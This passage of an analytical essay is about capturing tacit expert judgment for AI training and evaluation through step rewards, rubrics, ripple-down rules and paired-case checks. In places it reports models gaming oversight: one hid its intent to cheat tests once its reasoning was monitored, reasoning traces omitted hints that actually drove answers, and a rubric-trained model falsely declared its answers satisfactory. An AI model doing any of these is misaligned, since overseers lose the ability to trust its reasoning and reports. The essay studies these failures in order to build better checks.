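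When nobody can check a step directly, researchers often label it by its results. Math-Shepherd, for example, has a model continue from the step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when models carry out tasks, the value of a single action is not clear-cut and must similarly be determined from eventual outcomes. If six of eight continuations end in the right verdict after the alertness step, compared with four of eight before it, the step gets a good label. This label measures whether the step helps that model predict the verdict, so an invented step that hints at the answer would score just as well.

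### Step rewards in medicine

By 2026 researchers had brought process supervision into medicine, mostly by scoring written reasoning against medical knowledge. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot bad reasoning steps. They took medical exam questions and published cases with correct chains of reasoning, some written by experts and others by language models. They then had language models insert 14 kinds of error, such as contradicting an earlier step or leaving out a safety check. Eighty-six doctors from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The test set has 113,910 labelled steps.

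In one example, the reasoning includes an invented blood test result for a tumour marker, relies on it in later steps, and still reaches the correct diagnosis. Because the diagnosis is correct, outcome supervision would reward all of the reasoning, including the invented result.

The researchers asked 20 existing language models, some of them built for medicine, to judge the steps. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4 percent on a measure that combines catching bad steps with accepting good ones. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on similar examples scored 86.6 percent, but it still missed nearly half of the errors where a necessary earlier step was missing and about a third of the missing safety checks. Surgeons leave steps out when they teach, so a scorer trained on expert explanations may be weakest at catching omitted steps.

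Training on data that doctors had reviewed raised the share of bad steps the model found by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on correct reasoning from 5.6 to 2.1 percent. Zheng and colleagues accepted a doctor's correction only if at least two of three language models agreed with it, and they discarded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because the corrections failed this vote. This is a sensible way to remove careless mistakes, but it would also remove cases in which a doctor saw something the models did not, which are the most valuable cases for studying tacit knowledge.

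Doctors don't always agree with one another either. Two doctors who independently labelled the same 5,763 steps agreed on 84.7 percent of them (a score of 0.69 after correcting for chance). Those steps were written out, and many contained deliberate errors, so agreement about the cues behind a judgment made at a glance would probably be lower.

Rewarding good steps can improve answers as well as reasoning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, trained small language models to answer medical questions by searching for evidence. A judge model scored each step against criteria that clinicians had drawn up, such as whether the model had assessed the evidence it found. Training compared each step's score with those of other steps taken in similar situations, and combined the two signals as

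A = A_answer + 0.05 × A_step

where A, the "advantage", is how much better than its alternatives an attempt or a step turned out to be. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller model got 47.8 percent of questions right, compared with 41.0 percent when trained on outcomes alone. The larger one got 61.2 percent, compared with 56.5. The average gain is 5.8 points, as the abstract has it. (The introduction puts it at 10.8, which the results don't support.) Giving one process score to the whole attempt gained only 0.5 and 0.3 points, so most of the benefit came from attaching the scores to particular steps.

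This is the best evidence here that step rewards can beat outcome rewards outside mathematics. But the criteria came from textbook principles of evidence-based medicine and were not recovered from a quick judgment. The models also scored higher on the criteria after training, but they had trained on those criteria, so the scores were no longer an independent check.

In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) came closer to using expert reasoning. They trained models to answer questions about medical images. When an answer is wrong, their method penalises the bad steps that led to it, and the penalty is about 2.7 times as large for a bad first step as for a bad last one. A step counts as good if it agrees with a written reference explanation or helps to reach the known answer, and just mentioning that answer can count as helping. This lets a model take a route that the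 reference didn't describe, but the judge that rates the steps is given the correct answer, so it has the same advantage of hindsight as Fischhoff's readers.

Early failures, as measured by these criteria, fell from 58.6 to 13.4 percent. Because the models had trained on the criteria, their accuracy on five unfamiliar sets of images is better evidence. It was 2.5 to 4.0 percentage points higher than that of the untrained models. Jung and colleagues report that their method also beat training without step penalties.

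In some medical decisions, good clinicians disagree and no answer is plainly right. In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme on such decisions, starting with battlefield triage. It set out to measure attributes of trusted decision-makers, score how closely an algorithm matches a particular person, and test whether people are more willing to delegate to a close match. An attribute such as caution shows up across many decisions, so it should be easier to recover than the cue behind a single decision. But willingness to delegate measures trust, and a high score would not show that more casualties survive.

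### Training on reconstructed reasoning

Researchers have also tried to reconstruct the process behind a piece of work from the finished result alone. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025), Haozhe Wang and colleagues start with a good piece of writing and search for reasoning that could have led to it. A language model drafts the reasoning, proposes alternatives for each step, and keeps an alternative if it lowers the perplexity of the finished piece, making the text less surprising to the model. A small model trained on 20,000 of these reconstructions could compete with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at open-ended writing. That comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning helped beyond the effect of training on 20,000 good pieces of writing.

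Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Understanding by Reconstruction*. They took about 300,000 software projects from GitHub and had a language model simulate how someone might have planned and written each one, file by file. Wherever the simulation read or wrote a file, they substituted the real file, so only the reasoning was invented. They then improved the reasoning with the same perplexity search. Finally, they continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on each of three mixtures, which were identical except for the 12 percent that was raw code, simulated histories or improved histories.

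| Test | Raw code | Simulated histories | Improved histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| APTBench (software and research tasks) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

Most of the differences favour the histories, but they are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the best result there is four more correct programs. On APTBench, the improved histories did slightly worse than the unimproved ones. The reconstruction should have taught planning, among other things, but the score on APTBench's test of open-ended planning fell from 16.1 with raw code to 10.4 with improved histories.

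The histories are also unlikely to be true. The simulated programmer plans the whole project and then writes every file correctly, usually in a convenient order, whereas real programmers go back and fix things. Many projects on GitHub keep a record of their changes, so researchers could compare the simulated histories with what happened and test whether more accurate ones make better training data. If they don't, a reconstruction could be useful for training without being right about the expert.

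The perplexity search favours reasoning that gives away the result, because such reasoning makes the result easy to predict. This weakness matters more for judgment than for code. Applied to Riley's order to fire, the search would rank "this is a Silkworm missile" above any description of the first blip. An investigator would have to forbid steps that state the conclusion, and then look for cues that also predict what Riley did about other contacts.

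### Explanations and gaze from real experts

Explanations from real experts are scarce, and there is little evidence that they help. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, fine-tuned a model on about 100 explanations of literary choices, such as why one line of dialogue works better than another. The explanations came from conversations between a literary expert and a trained questioner, who was supposed to stop when more questions would only produce confabulation. An hour of conversation produced 10 to 20 explanations, which is much faster than the critical decision method.

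Zou and Xu tested the model on 20 pairs of literary options, measuring how much more strongly it connected the better option with its context than the worse one. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the test was one-sided and came from the best of seven points during training, which they chose partly by using the p-values. The improvement was not significant at five of the other six points. The model showed no improvement on 20 factual pairs, which is the result one would hope for, but so few pairs are weak evidence. It also became worse at predicting how published stories continue.

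Even a solid improvement would not have shown that the explanations caused it. To show that, Zou and Xu would have needed to train a second model on the experts' choices without the reasons, and ideally a third on reasons shuffled between cases. They also chose not to test what happens when one kind of knowledge is missing from the explanations, because they think expert judgment can't be separated into parts. They may be right, but without such a test developers have no way to find out which part of an explanation matters.

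Training on ready-made reasoning can even lower accuracy. In an additional experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both of their models on DeepSeek-R1 traces that had reached correct answers. Average accuracy rose by about two points, but only because of a very large gain on one benchmark of medical calculations. Each model got worse on five of the other six. Fine-tuning on the traces first also reduced the later gain from step rewards to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. The results suggest that worked reasoning helps most where there is a procedure to follow, which is where knowledge is least tacit. But the traces came from a machine, so human explanations might have different effects.

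Gaze can provide a training target without experts having to put their judgment into words. A developer can record where radiologists look on a mammogram and train a model to predict a map of those locations as well as the diagnosis, using the same two-part loss as a concept bottleneck. But as the trauma leaders' eye movements showed, people can look at something without using it. The half-second experiments also suggest that part of the signal radiologists use is spread through the whole breast, so training on a gaze map could draw the model away from that signal. A fair test would also train a model on mammograms paired with gaze maps from other patients. If the mismatched maps help just as much, the benefit comes from having an extra task rather than from where the radiologists looked.

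### Steps that only look right

Once a developer rewards steps that mention alertness, the model can earn the reward just by mentioning it. The model could write "The patient seems less responsive than this morning" about almost anyone, and a scorer that reads only the text can't verify whether it is true. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on scores from a process reward model can exploit the reward model's quirks without reasoning any better.

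Punishing bad steps can have the same effect as rewarding good ones. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat the tests, and had a second model read its reasoning and penalise any sign that it meant to cheat. With enough training, the model often went on cheating but no longer wrote down that it was going to, so its reasoning stopped being a useful check once the researchers made it a training target.

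For the alertness cue, the best protection is to check the step against something outside the text. The developer can give credit only if the claim matches an alertness score that a nurse recorded separately, and can withhold some of those scores from training for later testing. It also helps to include patients who were fully alert and still became very ill, because a model that has learned to mention drowsiness whenever it predicts trouble will wrongly describe them as drowsy.

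### Reasons that do not drive the answer

A step can be true and relevant but still have no effect on the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time, close to how often Maier's subjects mentioned the moving cord.

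Both of these models are old, and newer ones may report their reasons more accurately, but a developer can test any model directly. After the model has written that the patient is less alert, the developer changes the sentence to say that she is as alert as before, and lets the model continue to its prediction. If the predicted risk stays the same in case after case, the sentence doesn't affect the prediction. Changing the alertness recorded in the chart instead tests whether the model uses the cue at all, whatever it writes. A model could pass the second test and fail the first if it takes alertness from the chart and not from what it has written.

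A strict concept bottleneck passes the first test by design, because the answer can depend only on the predicted concepts. But the alertness estimate may reflect more than alertness. For example, the difference between 0.70 and 0.73 can carry information about the patient's blood pressure, which researchers call leakage. Rounding the estimate to yes or no removes most of this extra information but usually makes the predictions less accurate. If accuracy drops a lot, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and the patients whose predictions got worse are the ones to discuss with the nurses again.

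## Do recovered criteria work better as rubrics and checks?

Developers were trying to turn expert judgment into explicit criteria long before language models existed. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this step a bottleneck because it was slow and specialists struggled to state their rules. The rules also interfered with one another, so adding one to fix a case could break others. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes the same problem in hand-written rules for analysing questions.

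Paul Compton and R. Jansen proposed a way round this in 1990. According to the summary of their paper on the web page *Ripple Down Rules*, they argued that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion, and instead justify it in a way that fits the situation they are in. "Never" is too strong for slow decisions, but it suits recognition that takes half a second. If Compton and Jansen are right, an engineer shouldn't ask for general rules, but should wait until the system gets a case wrong and then ask the expert to justify a different answer for that case.

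### One correction at a time

In a ripple-down system, the expert only has to say how the case that went wrong differs from an earlier one. Experts are better at this, according to *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004), which describes how such a system stores the expert's answers.

Take an invented example from a laboratory that tests thyroid function. A high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) usually means that the thyroid is underactive, so the system starts with a rule that says so. Then a result arrives from a patient who already takes thyroxine, the standard treatment. The pathologist rejects the system's usual comment, because the patient's doctor knows the diagnosis and needs to hear that the dose may be too low. The system shows the pathologist the earlier patient alongside the new one, and the pathologist picks "takes thyroxine" as the difference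 that matters. The system attaches this as an exception beneath the rule that erred. Later the exception fails too, for a patient who started treatment only two weeks ago, since TSH takes about six weeks to settle. After both corrections, the rules look like this:

- If TSH is high, report "suggests an underactive thyroid".
  - But if the patient takes thyroxine, report "dose may be too low".
    - But if treatment began less than six weeks ago, report "too early to judge the dose".

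The system gives the comment of the last rule a case satisfies. A patient with normal TSH never reaches the exception about thyroxine, so the pathologist can add that exception without considering the other rules.

The method was first used for laboratory reports. In *Ripple down rules*, Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992) considered these the most successful application of medical expert systems, though acquiring and maintaining the rules was still a major problem. Pathology laboratories later used the method commercially. In 2006 Compton and three colleagues reported that one laboratory had added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, while its system interpreted about six million cases. Busy specialists will evidently keep correcting a system if each correction is quick. The figures don't measure how many comments were right, because specialists correct only the errors they notice. *Knowledge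 based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt to catch more errors by having the system flag cases beyond its competence so that an expert can help.

Comparing cases doesn't guarantee a true justification. If Klein's team had shown Riley the Silkworm's track next to an A-6's and asked him how they differed, he might have pointed to where the blips began, or he might have said again that one was faster. But with both tracks in front of him, he could have seen that the claim about speed was wrong.

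### How a rubric turns criteria into a score

A rubric is less sensitive to context than a set of ripple-down rules, because it usually applies every criterion and adds up the results. Suppose a developer turns what ward nurses have said into a rubric for the notes a model writes about patients:

- The note says whether the patient's alertness has changed (5 points).
- It compares the breathing rate with earlier readings (3 points).
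- It says when to check the patient again (1 point).
- It reports a sign that is not in the chart (−3 points).

A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria the note meets. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give the usual formula:

score = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total of the positive weights)

A note that covers alertness and the next check scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it also invents a sign, it scores 3/9, or 0.33.

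To turn the score into a reward, the developer has the model write several notes about the same patient. One common training method compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four notes score 0.33, 0.67, 0.67 and 1, the average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the best note more likely and the worst one less likely, and the two in the middle have no direct effect. The developer can also use the same rubric as a test by recording the scores without optimising the model for them.

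When a rubric adds up points, a note can make up for a serious omission with several minor strengths. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) avoids this by having a language model translate rubrics into programs, which can include conditions. If a question mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, the program can reward alternatives and penalise an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a warning. The fastest set of programs ran 192 times as fast as a language-model judge. But criteria precise enough to run as programs can still be poor criteria. On health questions, the best programs picked the better answer only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A fairly small judge model using the rubrics' original wording scored 52 percent, and GPT-5.5 with no rubric scored 64 percent.

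### Scoring answers or comparing them

If experts are better at comparing cases than at stating rules, they may also be better at comparing answers than at scoring them. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief, came from the legal AI company Harvey, along with rubrics written by legal experts.

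To get answers whose quality they knew in advance, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth of analysis and precision. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared three answers in pairs, switching methods from one task to the next.

| | Rubric | Side-by-side comparison |
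|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| How often the better answer came out ahead (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling the lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubrics did badly partly because two answers of different quality earned the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time.

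The better answers were also nearly always longer, so always choosing the longer one would have been right 99.3 percent of the time. To test the effect of length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after regenerating the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer about 57 percent of the time at equal length.

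That isn't much better than the rubrics' 54.2 percent. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody scored the longer answers with the rubrics, which may also favour length. A thorough legal answer may need to be long. But much of what the lawyers seemed to recognise may have been length, a cue anyone could use. Comparisons also had the smallest advantage among the most senior lawyers, who presumably had the most tacit knowledge to express.

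Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics. A comparison records only which answer a lawyer preferred, while a rubric can show where the rejected answer fell short, and an auditor can examine each criterion separately. They suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons, or deriving criteria from comparisons afterwards. They also accept that different rubrics might have done better.

### Criteria from comments and preferences

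Many experts have already written down part of their judgment in the margins of other people's drafts. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a rubric from such comments. The model then uses the rubric to predict what the expert wrote about particular passages, and a judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 on whether it raises the same concern. After each of ten rounds, the model revises the rubric to correct its mistakes. For research proposals, the first rubric had five criteria, such as missing citations and overly broad questions. The revised one had nine, including literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

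On new documents, predictions scored 2.90 on average without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one. However, seven of the nine tasks used comments that a language model had generated from existing rubrics, which makes a rubric easier to recover. With real comments, scores rose less, from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals, and the gain for proposals is no larger than the variation between runs.

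The model's input also identifies which passages the expert commented on. A rubric can therefore capture what an expert says about a bad passage without capturing what made the expert stop there, which was the whole puzzle in Riley's case. The model makes no predictions for passages without comments, which are like the quiet cases that interviewers forget to ask about.

Preferences are quicker to collect than comments. For *PReMISE* (2026), Roy, Pujari and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of answers for which people had chosen a favourite, had a language model list the differences within each pair, and merged these into 20 criteria. A judge using these criteria predicted people's choices in new pairs 65.0 percent of the time. Some criteria, such as length, often distinguished two answers but didn't show which one people preferred. Keeping only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually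 scored higher raised accuracy to 68.6 percent, about the same as the best rival method.

Roy and colleagues also tested how easy each rubric was to cheat. One model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A second model, which didn't know the scores, judged whether the answers defeated that purpose. These attacks succeeded 46.4 percent of the time against the original 20 criteria. Rewriting the criteria, for example by stating what should not earn credit, cut this to 36.0 percent and left agreement among judges about the same. These rates are uncertain because human annotators confirmed only 73 percent of the cheating that the second model reported.

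None of the six methods compared for deriving rubrics was best on every measure. Judges can agree because the same trick fools them all, and the method with the second-highest agreement between judges was also the easiest to cheat, at 51.7 percent.

### How close are generated rubrics to experts' own?

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a small model to write a rubric for each task and compared its criteria with those of experts. The model's rubrics matched 31 percent of the experts' criteria for chat questions and 47 percent for tasks with detailed instructions.

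They then trained the model further, rewarding rubrics that picked out the answer people preferred. The rubrics' average accuracy rose from 68.1 to 69.1 percent, but the share of experts' criteria they contained fell to 27 and 39 percent. General qualities such as accuracy often replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. Criteria can evidently become better at predicting which answer people prefer while becoming less like the ones experts would give.

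Tkachenko and colleagues used generated and expert rubrics to rank answers from eight models, then compared the rankings rather than the rubrics' wording. For the best of the six methods they tested, the correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.43. GPT-5.1 wrote the generated rubrics, so newer models may do better.

Training on those rubrics still helped. Afterward, a model with 9 billion parameters scored 20.5 percent higher on 500 new health questions, graded against physician-written criteria that hadn't been used in training. Some of the physicians' judgment may have reached the model indirectly, because the rubric writer had seen a human-written answer to each question. The researchers also didn't train a model on the physicians' own criteria, so it is unknown whether those would have worked better.

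### Criteria that change during grading

Experts' own criteria are not fixed either. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners grading language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift.

Several later methods deliberately revise their criteria in response to model outputs. Feedback-to-Rubrics does so after every round of predictions. Rubricon has a model write an answer that meets every current criterion, asks a reviewer what is still missing, and adds criteria to cover the gaps. Liu and Wang point out that criteria derived from particular answers may omit a requirement that all of those answers meet, or that all of them miss. Their rubrics, which the model wrote from the task alone, were closer to the experts'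 than rubrics from two systems that had learned by contrasting answers. But the experts had also worked from the task alone, so the comparison favoured Liu and Wang's rubrics.

When a grader changes a criterion, earlier scores are no longer comparable with later ones. The grader may have discovered something important or may just have become used to bad answers. To find out, a developer can save the output that prompted each change and mix some old outputs, unmarked, into later batches. Ripple-down systems do part of this automatically by keeping the case that prompted each rule.

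### Why keep a criterion out of training?

A check is informative only if a bad model would probably fail it. Suppose models that consider alertness meet a criterion about it 90 percent of the time, while models that ignore alertness use stock phrases to meet the criterion 30 percent of the time. A pass is then three times as likely from a model that considers alertness. After training on the criterion, both kinds might meet it 95 percent of the time, and a pass would no longer distinguish them. The developer would need other evidence to know whether the training had improved the model.

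Liu and Wang saw this happen when they trained a model on a reward from an earlier rubric-based system. On a test of general quality, graded by a language model, its score rose from 52.9 to 62.0. On a test of following instructions, graded by a program, the share of tasks on which it met every requirement fell from 72.1 to 63.4 percent. A developer who ran only the first test would have considered the training a success. The model had learned to end answers by declaring them satisfactory. Of its 541 answers on the second test, 56 explicitly claimed to have met the requirements, compared with one before training.

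*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where a rubric score for the whole solution rewarded visible effort, such as rechecking. On a competition test, the trained model got stuck rewriting and rechecking its steps in 48.1 percent of attempts, often without finishing. Attaching the rewards to individual steps reduced this to 26.5 percent. None of these rubrics came from an expert's half-second judgment, but the alertness criterion has the same weakness.

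The developer has to hold back the criterion itself or measure it in a different way. Holding back only some of the cases isn't enough, because a model that has learned to satisfy a rubric with stock phrases will do so for new patients too. A check also becomes less reliable if developers consult it too often. Someone who builds twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best result has optimised for the check, even though no version trained on it.

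Withholding a cue from training deprives the model of something useful it might have learned. The best cues to withhold are probably those that a good model could learn from outcomes. If the model picks one up without being told, that is evidence that it has learned what matters. A danger sign that hardly appears in the data is better used for training, because even a good model would have no other way to learn it.

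### When the check is wrong

A false cue does less harm in a check than in training, but it still does harm. If a developer had accepted Riley's explanation, the check would have required an alarm for contacts that accelerate, and a model that detected Silkworms would have failed it. The developer might then have spent weeks changing the model to pass the check, which would have turned the false cue into a training target.

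A true cue can also become obsolete. The distance at which a contact first appears, for example, would no longer be needed as a cue on a ship whose radar measures height. As models get better data and learn more from it, ignoring an expert's cue will more often be correct.

A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. The developer can collect real cases in which the model and the cue disagree and see which was right more often. If the model was usually right, the developer should narrow the check or drop it. In a hospital, the developer also has to allow for patients who stayed well because a nurse acted on the cue.

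### Building a check from paired cases

The most direct check is to give the model two cases that differ only in the cue. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) propose, but haven't tested, a way to find such cues. An analyst compares a case where a rule worked with a similar one where it failed, and looks for a single variable that explains the difference. For example, a company may tell its staff to empathise with upset customers before discussing solutions. This goes wrong with a customer who just wants to know the amount of a refund, so the variable is what the customer needs. If two variables are needed, the analyst splits the comparison in two. Staff have to be willing to describe their failures, and Li and Zhao warn that staff may keep quiet if the record identifies them.

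To check for alertness, a developer could take 200 charts of fully alert patients, copy each one, and in the copy change one entry from "chatting" to "answers only when prompted" and remove anything that contradicts the change. Nurses who don't know the purpose of the test then say whether each chart is believable and which of the two patients they would see first. The model predicts the risk for both versions.

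Two more sets of pairs help interpret the result. In one, the edit adds something irrelevant, such as a note that the patient prefers the window open. In the other, the patient has just had a sedative, so drowsiness is expected and should matter less.

| Change in predicted risk | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with drowsiness, less so after a sedative, and not with the irrelevant edit | The model uses the cue and allows for context | Compare the size of the rise with real outcomes |
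| Does not rise with drowsiness | The model ignores the cue or already has the information from elsewhere in the chart | Compare the model and the cue on real patients |
| Rises just as much after a sedative | The model uses the cue without allowing for context | Look for false alarms among sedated patients |
| Changes with the irrelevant edit too | The model reacts to editing, or to wording | Repair the pairs before drawing any conclusion |

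The second row is the hardest to interpret. If breathing rate and blood pressure already show how ill the patient is, drowsiness may add nothing, and the model's answer could be right. Pairs can also describe patients who are extremely rare, such as someone who is barely responsive but has perfect vital signs. The nurses should reject these pairs, because a model's answer about such a patient is weak evidence of how it would perform on the ward.

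Paired cases are harder to satisfy with stock phrases than a written criterion is, because the model has to change its prediction from one case to the other. But a model trained on such pairs may learn to react to the edited phrase without learning to recognise drowsy patients from anything else in their charts.

### When experts disagree

All of this assumes that experts agree on which patient they would see first. In the legal study, a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers only 66.2 percent of the time. When experts disagree, a developer can average their judgments, keep them separate or send the case to a person. Which option is best depends on why they disagree.

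Averaging experts' judgments works well when their errors are independent. Each pair of quality levels in each task had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 67 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93 percent of the time, which helps to explain why pooling the lawyers' judgments recovered the intended order so well. But averaging reinforces errors the experts share. When the weaker answers were longer, individual lawyers chose the better one less than half the time, so consulting more lawyers would have made a wrong majority more likely.

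As with the radiologists, showing experts some cases twice helps show how much of their disagreement is noise, which the developer can average out. If each expert is consistent but they still disagree, one nurse may be relying on breathing and another on skin colour, and both cues may be valid. It is then better to keep their labels separate, test both cues against outcomes, and have the model report any remaining disagreement.

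Asking what distinguishes two cases also helps when experts disagree. Two pathologists may disagree because only one of them is thinking of patients on thyroxine, and adding an exception for those patients resolves the disagreement. If they disagree about the same case with the same information, there is no difference to base an exception on, so someone with the authority has to decide.

Sometimes both experts would agree if they knew one more fact. Li and Zhao suggest that the system should then find it out or ask a person for it. An instruction to "ask a nurse whether the patient has just had a sedative, if the chart doesn't show it" gives the nurse a question that takes a few seconds to answer, while "send complex cases to a nurse" leaves out what the nurse should do.
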